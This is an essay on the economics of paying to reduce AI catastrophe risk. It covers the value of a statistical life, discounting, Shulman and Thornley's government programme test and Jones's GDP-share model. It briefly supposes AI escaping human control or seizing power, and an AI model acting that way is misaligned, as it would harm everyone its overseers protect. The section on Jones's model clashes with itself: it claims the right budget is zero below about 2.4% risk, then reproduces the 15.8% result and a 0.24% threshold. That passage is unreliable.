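# Willingness to pay for lower AI catastrophe risk, compared with actual safety spending

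## How economists put a price on avoiding mass death

Advanced AI might one day kill billions of people, or everyone, either because someone uses it to make a weapon or because it escapes human control. Safety research, testing and regulation could lower that risk, but they cost money. Economists already have tools for deciding how much a society should pay to prevent deaths, since governments face that question whenever they limit a pollutant or redesign a road. Several writers have applied those tools to AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treated existential risk as the risk of human extinction and concluded that society is very likely spending too little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reached the same conclusion about US government efforts to prevent nuclear war, engineered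 pandemics and AI disasters.

Economists start with willingness to pay (WTP), the most that a person or a society would give up for a stated reduction in risk. WTP is therefore the most worth spending on that reduction, even if it can be had for less. A homeowner who would pay up to $500 for a smoke alarm, but finds one for $20, has no reason to spend the other $480.

### The value of a statistical life

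Hardly anyone can name a sensible price for avoiding their own certain death, so economists ask what people would pay to reduce small risks. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person, and the agency thought the name misleading enough to propose replacing it with "value of mortality risk reduction".

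Most American estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than otherwise similar safe jobs, and economists infer the VSL from the difference. Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* describes this approach, which economists call the hedonic wage method. If a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more, then 10,000 workers in that job together receive an extra $10 million for one expected death, which implies a VSL of $10 million. Purchases of bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags give similar evidence. The main alternative is to ask people in surveys what they would pay for a lower risk of death. According to Shulman and Thornley, European agencies tend to rely on surveys and American ones mainly on wages.

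In its guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2024) lists 26 estimates of the value of a statistical life, ranging from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. The agency fitted a distribution to them and took its mean, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. The underlying research is also old. *Revisiting EPA's Value per Statistical Life* (Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick, 2024) traces the figure to 17 wage studies and five surveys from 1974 to 1991. EPA concedes that the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error.

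Other departments use higher figures. The Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to the current table in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). For the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. Agencies had relied on this kind of valuation for decades under successive administrations, according to The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*. But in January 2026, EPA decided to stop counting health benefits in dollars when it sets air pollution limits, as Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*. HHS published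 its new figures two months later, so the method is still in use elsewhere in government.

To apply the value of a statistical life (VSL) from workplace risks to a catastrophe, economists multiply it by the risk of death. Jones uses a VSL of $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $33 trillion for 330 million Americans. GDP per person is around $85,000, so the average American would be giving up more than a year's income. That could be reasonable because the money protects the rest of a life, perhaps 40 years or more. Jones spreads the payment over the 10 to 20 years in which the risk might materialise and gets 5–10% of income a year, before accounting for whether the spending would work.

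Economists dispute whether the value of a statistical life (VSL) can be used to price mass death. This is a large extrapolation, because people reveal their VSL when facing risks of around 1 in 10,000, not 1 in 100, and facing them one at a time.

### Willingness to pay, benefit-cost ratios and budgets

The $33 trillion is the value of lowering the risk by one percentage point, not a recommended budget. Suppose the chance of AI killing every American this decade is 1%, and the government can choose among five measures, each of which would lower that risk by 0.1 percentage points. Each measure is then worth $3.3 trillion. The measures' costs are invented.

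| Measure | Cost | Benefit | Benefit-cost ratio | Cost per pp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.1 trillion | $3.3 trillion | 33 | $1 trillion |
| B | $0.4 trillion | $3.3 trillion | 8.3 | $4 trillion |
| C | $1 trillion | $3.3 trillion | 3.3 | $10 trillion |
| D | $3 trillion | $3.3 trillion | 1.1 | $30 trillion |
| E | $10 trillion | $3.3 trillion | 0.33 | $100 trillion |

Total willingness to pay to remove the risk is $33 trillion, regardless of what the table contains. It would still be $33 trillion if no measure worked, but the right budget would then be zero.

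A benefit-cost ratio applies to one programme. Measure A returns 33 times its cost, which is an excellent reason to fund it but doesn't show how much the government should spend overall. Ratios for bundles can also mislead. All five measures together cost $14.5 trillion and bring $16.5 trillion in benefits, so the bundle passes a cost-benefit test even though measure E wastes $6.7 trillion.

The optimal safety budget is $4.5 trillion, enough for A to D. It buys $13.2 trillion in benefits, and the next purchase would cost more than it is worth. Economists choose the budget that minimizes x + δ(x)L, where x is spending, δ(x) is the probability of catastrophe at that level of spending, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens (here 330 million lives at $10 million each, or $3,300 trillion). At that budget, −δ′(x)L = 1, which means the last dollar spent lowers the expected loss by one dollar.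 The government should therefore keep buying until further reductions in risk cost $33 trillion per percentage point.

Changing the value of life affects willingness to pay and the budget by different amounts. With the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, willingness to pay rises to about $47 trillion, but the budget stays at $4.5 trillion because measure E is still too expensive. With the low HHS figure of $6.6 million, willingness to pay falls by a third, while the budget falls by two-thirds, to $1.5 trillion, because measure D is no longer worth its cost. The cost-effectiveness of safety measures can therefore matter as much as the value of life.

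Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, was among the first to reason about extinction in this way. His 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* dealt with dangers that could, as Parson's (2007) review put it, "end advanced civilization, all of humanity, or life on earth". Resources for the Future's *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid* reports his rule of thumb that investment in prevention should equal the expected loss, which is the cost of the disaster times its probability. In the example above, the expected loss is the $33 trillion ceiling, more than seven times the optimal budget, so the rule is better for spotting neglect than for setting a budget.

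Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a figure that a hostile review in Mises Daily cited as a reductio ad absurdum of the whole method. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year amounts to an expected loss of $600 million a year. The United States was then spending about $4 million a year on detecting asteroids. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) insisted on comparing annual costs with annual expected losses, not total ones.

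Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing an asteroid impact large enough to cause human extinction. He counted the value of all future human lives, which makes almost any reduction in risk look cheap. Shulman and Thornley object to governments counting such benefits when they apply ordinary cost-effectiveness thresholds, because a government that funded everything that passed would spend more than most of its citizens would accept. Their own calculation and Jones's main one leave out future generations.

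### Discounting

Prevention costs money now, but its benefits come later, so analysts reduce the value of those benefits using an annual discount rate, r. They do this partly because money spent today could have earned a return elsewhere, and partly because people prefer to have good things sooner. To find today's value of a benefit that arrives in t years, they divide it by (1 + r)^t. If the $33 trillion benefit arrives in ten years, it is worth $27.1 trillion today at 2%, $24.6 trillion at 3% and $16.8 trillion at 7%.

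The choice of discount rate changes present value by less than a factor of two over a decade, but by a factor of about 45 over a century. A benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $52,000 today at 3% and about $1,150 at 7%.

The US Office of Management and Budget instructs agencies on cost-benefit analysis in Circular A-4, whose 2003 version used discount rates of 3% and 7%. The 2023 revision lowered the central rate to 2% and replaced the 7% rate with a different way of accounting for lost investment. *Circular A-4*, a 2025 journal article named after the document, reviews these changes. The office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records.

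Rising incomes have the opposite effect, because richer people pay more for safety. HHS therefore raises its central VSL from $14.1 million for 2026 to $15.6 million for 2035, before discounting. Jones discounts future well-being instead of future dollars, at about 1% a year.

### Risk aversion and the upper limit on utility

Economists call how well off a person is "utility" and assume that each extra dollar adds less of it than the one before. Risk aversion, written θ (theta), measures how quickly that added utility shrinks. At a theta of 1, a person is indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve their consumption. At a theta of 2, they refuse the toss because they would lose more utility from the halving than they would gain from the doubling.

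Jones writes the utility of consuming c in a year as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ)

where ū is a constant that captures the value of being alive at all. With theta equal to 2 this becomes ū − 1/c. Set today's consumption at 1. Doubling it adds 1/2 to utility, doubling it again adds 1/4, then 1/8, and all the doublings there could ever be add up to 1. Utility climbs towards ū and never reaches it. Any theta above 1 produces such a ceiling. At a theta of exactly 1, where the formula turns into a logarithm, every doubling adds the same amount and there is no limit.

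With Jones's inputs, the ceiling on utility is low. A VSL of $10 million over 40 remaining years comes to $250,000 a year, about 4.5 times average annual consumption of $56,000. Today's utility is then 4.5 and ū is 5.5, so unlimited wealth would make a year of life only about 22% better. Someone with those preferences would refuse any gamble with more than about an 18% chance of death, however large the prize. Theta therefore matters a great deal when AI could bring both great wealth and catastrophe, because the sooner extra wealth stops adding much utility, the more survival is worth relative to further wealth.

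A high theta also makes the dollar value of life grow faster than income. Under the same formula, doubling consumption more than quadruples what a person would pay for a year of life, because each dollar they give up matters less to them. HHS assumes that the VSL rises only in proportion to income, and EPA's assumptions have ranged from that down to almost no rise. A model in which AI makes everyone rich will therefore produce a much larger willingness to pay than an agency's method would.

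### Why nobody pays

Work that lowers extinction risk can go unfunded even when its benefits are large, because protection from extinction is a public good. It covers everyone, so nobody can withhold it from people who did not contribute. A $1 billion project that lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points is worth $33 billion to Americans together but only $100 to each of them. A company with 5,000 employees that funded the project would be buying them $500,000 worth of safety, so both the individual and the company would do better to let someone else pay.

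Countries are in the same position on a larger scale. Shulman and Thornley imagine a $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their conservative assumptions, the programme would be too expensive for the United States alone but worth funding for a group of countries that shared the cost.

AI companies create the risk as well as failing to pay to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the companies' race is a prisoner's dilemma, where each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. A lab that slows down gives up its lead and expects its rivals to carry on, and it may also believe that it is more careful than they are. Shulman and Thornley add that, other things being equal, the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a dangerous system, so the average developer's caution offers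 less protection than one might hope.

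## Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test of a government programme

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a large government programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would pass the cost-benefit test that US agencies apply to road safety. They count only catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, and only the American lives saved. Although most of their assumptions are unfavourable to the programme, they estimate that its benefits would be about 1.6 times its cost.

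### The risk to one American

No catastrophe of this size has ever happened, so its probability can't be estimated from past frequencies. Shulman and Thornley take their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* estimated the main threats to humanity over the next hundred years. Ord gave AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He multiplied the chance of human-level AI by 2120 (50%) by the chance that it would then destroy humanity's potential (20%). He put engineered pandemics at 3% and a full-scale nuclear war at 5%.

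If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people kills at least five in every nine. If Americans are no safer than anyone else, each of them has at least a 1.03% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade. Some will die of other causes first, so Shulman and Thornley settle on about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

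Ord's three figures don't measure quite the same thing. His 10% for AI includes takeovers that leave most people alive but permanently powerless, which would not kill 5 billion people. His pandemic figure understates the chance of that many deaths, because it leaves out plagues that kill billions but from which humanity recovers. The nuclear figure is the chance of a war, and Shulman and Thornley assume that every such war would kill 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Shulman expects fewer deaths, though, and both put the chance of war nearer 3%. Excluding nuclear war would lower the estimated risk to about 1.35% per decade.

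Spreading Ord's 10% AI risk evenly over the century gives about 1.05% per decade. Shulman and Thornley admit that the worst of the danger could be more than a decade away, but they expect advanced AI sooner than Ord did. They cite a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave even odds of AI outperforming humans at every task by 2059. If they are right, an even spread puts too much of the AI risk in the later decades of the century.

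### What the programme buys

The programme combines measures that others had already proposed. For pandemics, it includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for signs of new pathogens. To lower nuclear risk, the United States would take its land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert, among other steps. On AI, the government would fund research on how to make powerful systems do what people intend, how those systems work internally, and what policies and institutions are needed to govern them. Shulman and Thornley's cost estimates total $319.6 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion.

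They then assume that the programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that comes to 181,500 expected lives saved. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

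About a fifth of the life-years saved would belong to children born between 2025 and 2035. Excluding those life-years, the benefit is $517 billion, so the programme passes the cost-benefit test even if the government counts only benefits to Americans who are already alive.

Shulman and Thornley chose several of these inputs to make the test harder to pass. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, when its main figure was $11.8 million, and 7% was the highest discount rate in federal guidance. They also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that no benefits arrive until the end of the decade. They leave out deaths abroad, as well as smaller disasters that the same measures would help prevent. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 5 million expected lives worldwide, less than 4% of them American.

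Even so, the programme passes the cautious version of the test by a modest margin. An earlier podcast episode, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, valued each life at $4 million, which makes the death of every American a $1,300 trillion disaster. At that value, the benefit in the cautious calculation falls to $369 billion, so the programme fails at its rounded-up cost but passes at the unrounded $319.6 billion.

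Shulman and Thornley also estimate the benefit as health economists do, by putting a value on each extra year of life in good health. At $100,000 a year, the benefit is $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite for medical treatments, it would be half that. Shulman and Thornley reject the lower threshold because it dates from the mid-1990s and has not been adjusted for inflation or rising incomes since then. They believe many of the programme's individual measures would meet it anyway.

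Shulman and Thornley's less cautious version uses the $11.8 million value of life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider a better estimate than 0.1. The benefit is then $8.05 trillion, just over 20 times the cost. Most of the increase over the more cautious version comes from the larger risk reduction. With the reduction held at 0.1 percentage points, the other two changes raise the ratio only to about 4.

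### How little the AI spending has to achieve

AI safety and governance make up about 3% of the programme's cost. Shulman and Thornley say in a footnote that this work "might cost up to $10 billion" over the decade. Nearly all the rest is biodefence, including $88.2 billion that the Biden administration requested for five years, which Shulman and Thornley double to cover ten.

On the cautious figures, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth $6.46 trillion. That is about a fifth of the $33 trillion from Jones's inputs, which assume a higher value of life, no survivors and no discounting. Dividing the cost of each part of the programme by $6.46 trillion gives the number of percentage points by which that part would have to lower the risk to break even.

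| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years | Risk reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Biodefence in the Biden request, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion | 0.027 pp |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | $122.4 billion | 0.019 pp |
| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | 0.0001 pp |
| Nuclear measures | up to $10 billion | 0.0015 pp |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion | 0.0015 pp |
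| Total | $319.6 billion | 0.049 pp |

To pass the test, the AI spending therefore needs about a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe this decade, which would save about 2,800 American lives in expectation. That chance is equivalent to cutting the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. Counting only people alive today raises the required cut to 0.0019 percentage points, while using the $11.8 million value of life and the 3% discount rate lowers it to about 0.0006 percentage points.

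If the risk from AI is 1.05% this decade, the $10 billion of AI spending has to remove only about one part in 700 of that risk to be justified. Biodefence costs much more and has to remove about 15% of Ord's pandemic risk. Even if Ord's AI estimate is ten times too high, the $10 billion would be easy to defend as long as it removed more than about 1.5% of that lower risk.

Biodefence has other benefits, though. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, so the measures would need to prevent only one in five of them. They can therefore justify nearly all of the programme's cost without forecasting an unprecedented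 disaster. They offer no similar argument for the AI spending, whose justification depends on a forecast about technology that doesn't exist yet.

The favourable result for the whole programme also doesn't show that its AI part is worthwhile, because Shulman and Thornley never divide the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk among the measures. The ratio of benefits to costs would be the same if the AI work achieved nothing and the other measures delivered the full reduction. If the AI work contributed in proportion to its cost, it would lower the risk by about 0.003 percentage points, twice what it needs to break even. It could contribute far more, since AI accounts for over half of the risk on Ord's figures.

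The $10 billion is a rough guess at what some useful work might cost, not an estimate of the optimal safety budget. Shulman and Thornley had already used it in the 2023 version of the chapter. At $1 billion a year, it was more than ten times what they thought the world was spending on catastrophic AI risk. On the cautious figures, willingness to pay to remove the AI risk entirely would be about $6.8 trillion. The optimal budget is somewhere below that, but finding it would require an estimate of what each additional $10 billion would achieve, which they don't provide.

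### Where the 0.1 percentage points comes from

The calculation depends most on the claim that the programme would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and Shulman and Thornley have the least evidence for that claim. They say that a full defence would take more room than they have, so they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that resemble ours in 2025 and differ only in the things we are unsure about. They claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, which they call "a low bar".

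The thought experiment makes the number easier to picture, but it isn't evidence that the programme could achieve it. How hard it is to save one world in 1,000 depends on how many of those worlds are heading for catastrophe. On Ord's figures, 18 or 19 are, and saving one of them for $400 billion seems achievable. If the true risk were 0.2%, only two worlds would be in danger and the programme would have to save half of them, which is much harder to believe.

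This is the only use of Ord's probabilities in the cost-benefit test. The benefits are calculated from the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, not from the 1.85%. A sceptic who thinks the risk is a tenth as large would therefore have to estimate how much of that smaller risk the programme would remove, rather than simply divide the benefits by ten.

The programme as a whole has limited room for error. At a cost of $400 billion, it breaks even on the cautious figures if it lowers the risk by 0.062 percentage points, or by 0.077 if only people alive today count. If Shulman and Thornley have overestimated its effectiveness by a factor of two, it fails the cautious test. If they are right that 0.5 percentage points is the better estimate, the programme could be one-eighth as effective as that and still break even.

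Some individual measures could also fail to be worth their cost even though the overall ratio is 1.6. And one measure may reduce the benefit of another. In Shulman and Thornley's example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability and an observatory would halve the second. Either one alone lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other lowers it by only another 0.25. A government following the cost-benefit rule would have to test each measure given the others it had already funded.

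The AI part is more secure because it has much less to achieve, but a 1-in-65,000 chance is also far too small to check. The money could achieve nothing if researchers don't find anything useful in time, or if the companies building the most dangerous systems ignore the findings, which is more likely if those companies are outside the United States. The work could also backfire, for example if safety research made AI systems easier to sell and so sped up their development. The programme's value depends on its net effect, so if it is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, it is worth nothing, however small both chances are. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of the nuclear measures.

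The $10 billion still looks worth spending. To reject it, someone would have to think that the danger from AI this decade is tiny, that research and regulation have almost no influence on it, or that such efforts are about as likely to do harm as good. The case for the full $400 billion is weaker if it rests only on preventing global catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley's appeal to ordinary pandemics is probably the better argument for most of that spending.

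Published work has done little to settle the matter. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites the chapter among recent cost-benefit studies of catastrophe. Its main model also assumes effectiveness rather than measuring it, by supposing that humanity halves all the risks it has created for itself over the next century.

### Leaving future generations out

In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority today. Shulman and Thornley wrote their chapter for that collection but want governments to set catastrophe policy without relying on longtermism.

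A well-known longtermist argument holds that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future people from living good lives. Shulman and Thornley see two problems with using this argument to guide policy. Many people don't accept that failing to bring future people into existence is such a loss. The argument would also justify almost any sacrifice by people alive now for a tiny reduction in extinction risk.

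Shulman and Thornley give examples of what a government might do if it took the argument literally. It could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from any technology that carried even a very small existential risk. It could build sealed underground colonies whose residents would be trained to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care and parks. They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and maintain it. They also think it would be wrong to impose it.

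A policy based on cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety, so it rarely costs them much more than the protection is worth to them. The method is also familiar to the US government. Agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration, though the EPA has recently retreated from the practice.

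Shulman and Thornley also argue that this modest policy would lower existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They reason that the most promising measures, including AI safety research, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and that the remaining measures are expensive and do less good, partly because the better ones would already have dealt with much of the danger. For AI, this is plausible but unproven. A government that used the cautious figures would fund any measure costing less than about $6.5 trillion per percentage point of risk reduction, which would include most measures proposed so far. But Shulman and Thornley have no data on how quickly the returns to AI safety spending decline. If they decline slowly, a longtermist government would keep buying substantial risk reductions long after an ordinary one had stopped.

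Refuges are an exception, because a bunker that shelters a few thousand people would do too little for the average citizen to pass a test based on citizens' own safety. Its occupants might still save humanity from extinction. Shulman and Thornley would let governments fund refuges on the basis of what they call altruistic willingness to pay, the amount citizens would give up for the sake of their moral commitments. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. The Justice Department set a precedent when it wrote a rule on access to buildings and considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do.

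Longtermists would still be free to persuade their fellow citizens to care more about the distant future, which would raise the amount citizens are willing to pay. Citizens may be receptive. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped out humanity, and that rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences. But Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should not press governments, even in private, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay. They argue that citizens' preferences deserve respect, and that people who suspect longtermists of wanting to sacrifice the present will refuse to work with them on measures that would benefit everyone.

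A longtermist doesn't have to support the extreme policy that Shulman and Thornley warn against. Someone can care a great deal about future generations and still believe that there are limits to what a government may demand of people alive today. Ord, for example, suggested that the world might eventually spend about 1% of its output on protecting humanity's future, which wouldn't require abolishing Social Security. That is about seven times the share of output that the programme in the chapter would need, at about $40 billion a year, or 0.14% of American GDP.

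## Jones's model of the share of GDP worth spending

Shulman and Thornley valued one programme but couldn't say how large the whole safety budget should be, because they had no estimate of how much each extra dollar would lower the risk. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes a formula for this effect and solves for the budget. He finds that if AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over the next decade, the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on lowering that risk, nearly as much as it spends on health care.

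The figure appears to depend on mismatched units. With consistent units, the same inputs give an optimal safety budget of zero, and the risk has to exceed about 2.4% before any spending is worthwhile.

### The Covid comparison

Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 1.3 million Americans and had a mortality rate he puts at around 0.3%. Staying home and closing businesses cost the country nearly 4% of GDP. He argues that if Americans gave up that much in response to a 0.3% risk, and the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice could make sense for AI.

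At today's incomes, 4% of GDP is about $3,400 per person. With a $10 million value of a statistical life (VSL), avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000. Jones (2025) therefore called the 4% conservative, if anything, in his San Francisco Fed talk *AI and Economic Growth*. In 2020, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would pay 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the COVID-19 pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

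The comparison is only suggestive. The 0.3% is the share of people who died despite the precautions, so it doesn't measure how much risk the 4% loss of GDP removed. Some of that loss also came from disruption that nobody chose. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

Someone who stays at home during a pandemic mostly protects themselves, and a government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first, but a country that prevents AI from causing extinction protects everyone on Earth. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's work, argues that this makes asteroid defence a closer parallel.

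Chevalier estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on asteroid defence from 2015 to 2024, when NASA showed that it could knock an asteroid off course. She guesses that this work halved the danger, which over ten years lowers the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population by about 1 in 83,000. If the work cost $3 billion, a deliberately generous figure, this implies a value of about $750,000 for each of 340 million lives. She compares this with $7.5 million, the value in Jones's model of a life with ten fewer years remaining.

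Her estimate is probably somewhat low, because it treats an asteroid big enough to destroy a city as if it would kill everyone in the country. Counting only asteroids that could end civilisation raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still far below $7.5 million. Low spending doesn't prove that people care little about extinction, because, as Chevalier also suggests, the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities and so put little pressure on governments to spend more. In a 2023 survey that she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence at all.

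### Consumption now, survival later

Jones imagines a single person who stands for the whole population. This person has an income y for a period of T years and divides it between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. At the end of the period there is a one-time chance, δ(x), that AI kills everyone. If that doesn't happen, the person goes on to enjoy a future worth V. They choose x to maximise

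u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y

The first term is the pleasure of consuming now. The second is the value of the future multiplied by the chance of living to see it, with β discounting it because it comes later. The best choice of x satisfies the first-order condition

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is the well-being that the person loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the well-being they expect to gain because that dollar makes survival slightly more likely. If the left side is larger, they are spending too much on safety. This is the first section's rule for an optimal safety budget, −δ′(x)L = 1, except that each remaining dollar is worth more to people as they give up more consumption, so they stop sooner than a rule based on dollars alone would imply.

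Jones rearranges the condition to show what determines the share of income, s, that should go to safety:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)c)

Here η is the elasticity of risk with respect to spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last factor is the value of the future as a multiple of current consumption. Jones suggests that η is at least 0.01, takes the risk to be 1%, and puts the value of the future at 180 times annual consumption. Multiplying these three values implies that the country should spend 1.8% of GDP a year.

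These inputs are placeholders. In slides from July 2025, Jones used an elasticity ten times as large and a risk one-tenth as large, and got the same 1.8%. The elasticity can't be constant in his full model, so he needs an explicit curve relating spending to risk.

### The risk curve and its inputs

The curve is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

With no safety spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, so even an infinite budget would leave a risk of (1 − φ)δ₀. N is the number of people, each of whom spends x, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as they spend more. Each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before.

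α is hard to judge intuitively, so Jones replaces it with ξ (xi), the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent its entire GDP on AI safety for one year. He sets ξ at one half. In the example from his August 2025 slides, a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625% and a third to about 0.56%, but it would never fall below 0.5%.

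| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without safety spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove, φ | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| Share of removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP, ξ | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| Value of life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk arrives, T | 10 | 5–20 |
| Risk aversion, θ | 2 | fixed |
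| Annual discount factor | 0.99 | fixed |
| Weight on future generations | 0 | fixed |

The 180 comes from dividing a $10 million value of life by average consumption of about $56,000 a year. The person in the model is 40 and has 40 years left to live, but only 30 will remain when the risk arrives, so Jones scales the $10 million down to $7.5 million. Ten years of discounting at 1% then reduces it to about $6.8 million, or 122 years of consumption.

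The model treats GDP and consumption as the same thing. But GDP per person is higher, at around $85,000, so a life is worth fewer years of GDP than of consumption. Using GDP throughout would cut the value of life in the model by about a third.

### The results

Let s be the share of income that people spend on safety in each of the ten years. With the baseline inputs, the first-order condition becomes

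e^(6.93s) = 4.23(1 − s)²

The 6.93 is ten years multiplied by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, because spending one year's GDP halves the removable risk. The 4.23 is 6.93 multiplied by the removable risk (0.005) and the value of life (122). Both sides equal about 3 at s = 0.158, which gives the 15.8%.

Jones then changes one input at a time.

| Case | Optimal spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
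|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
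| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Modest altruism toward future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Halving the value of life has the same effect on spending as halving the risk, because the equation multiplies the two. Spending falls if safety work becomes much less effective, because the work is then poor value. It also falls if the work becomes much more effective, because a smaller budget then removes most of the danger.

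The last case adds one future generation, the same size as the present population. Jones values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, because a newborn has about twice as long to live. Longtermists would consider this very little weight to give the future, but it nearly doubles the optimal budget.

### When the best budget is zero

The curve has a finite slope at the start, so the first dollar buys only a limited reduction in risk. If even that reduction is worth less than a dollar, the best budget is zero, because later dollars achieve less still. Jones gives an approximate test for this. Spending should be zero if

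ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

where willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, as a share of GDP. In the baseline that value is about 60% of a year's GDP, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would have to fall by a factor of three for zero to be optimal. He notes that this would happen if the removable share of the risk, or the effectiveness of spending, were five times lower, or if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

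The test is slightly too strict about spending because it uses 0.5 instead of 0.693. In the exact equation, the baseline value is 4.23, so spending nothing is optimal only if the risk is below about 0.24%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from the ranges in the first table. The optimal safety budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of the runs, zero in 33%, and between zero and 1% in only about 2%.

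With modest altruism, the average rises to 18.4% of GDP, and the share of runs in which the optimal spending is zero falls to 15%. If the top of the risk range is raised from 2% to 10%, without any altruism, the average is 20.7% and the optimal spending is zero in 13% of runs.

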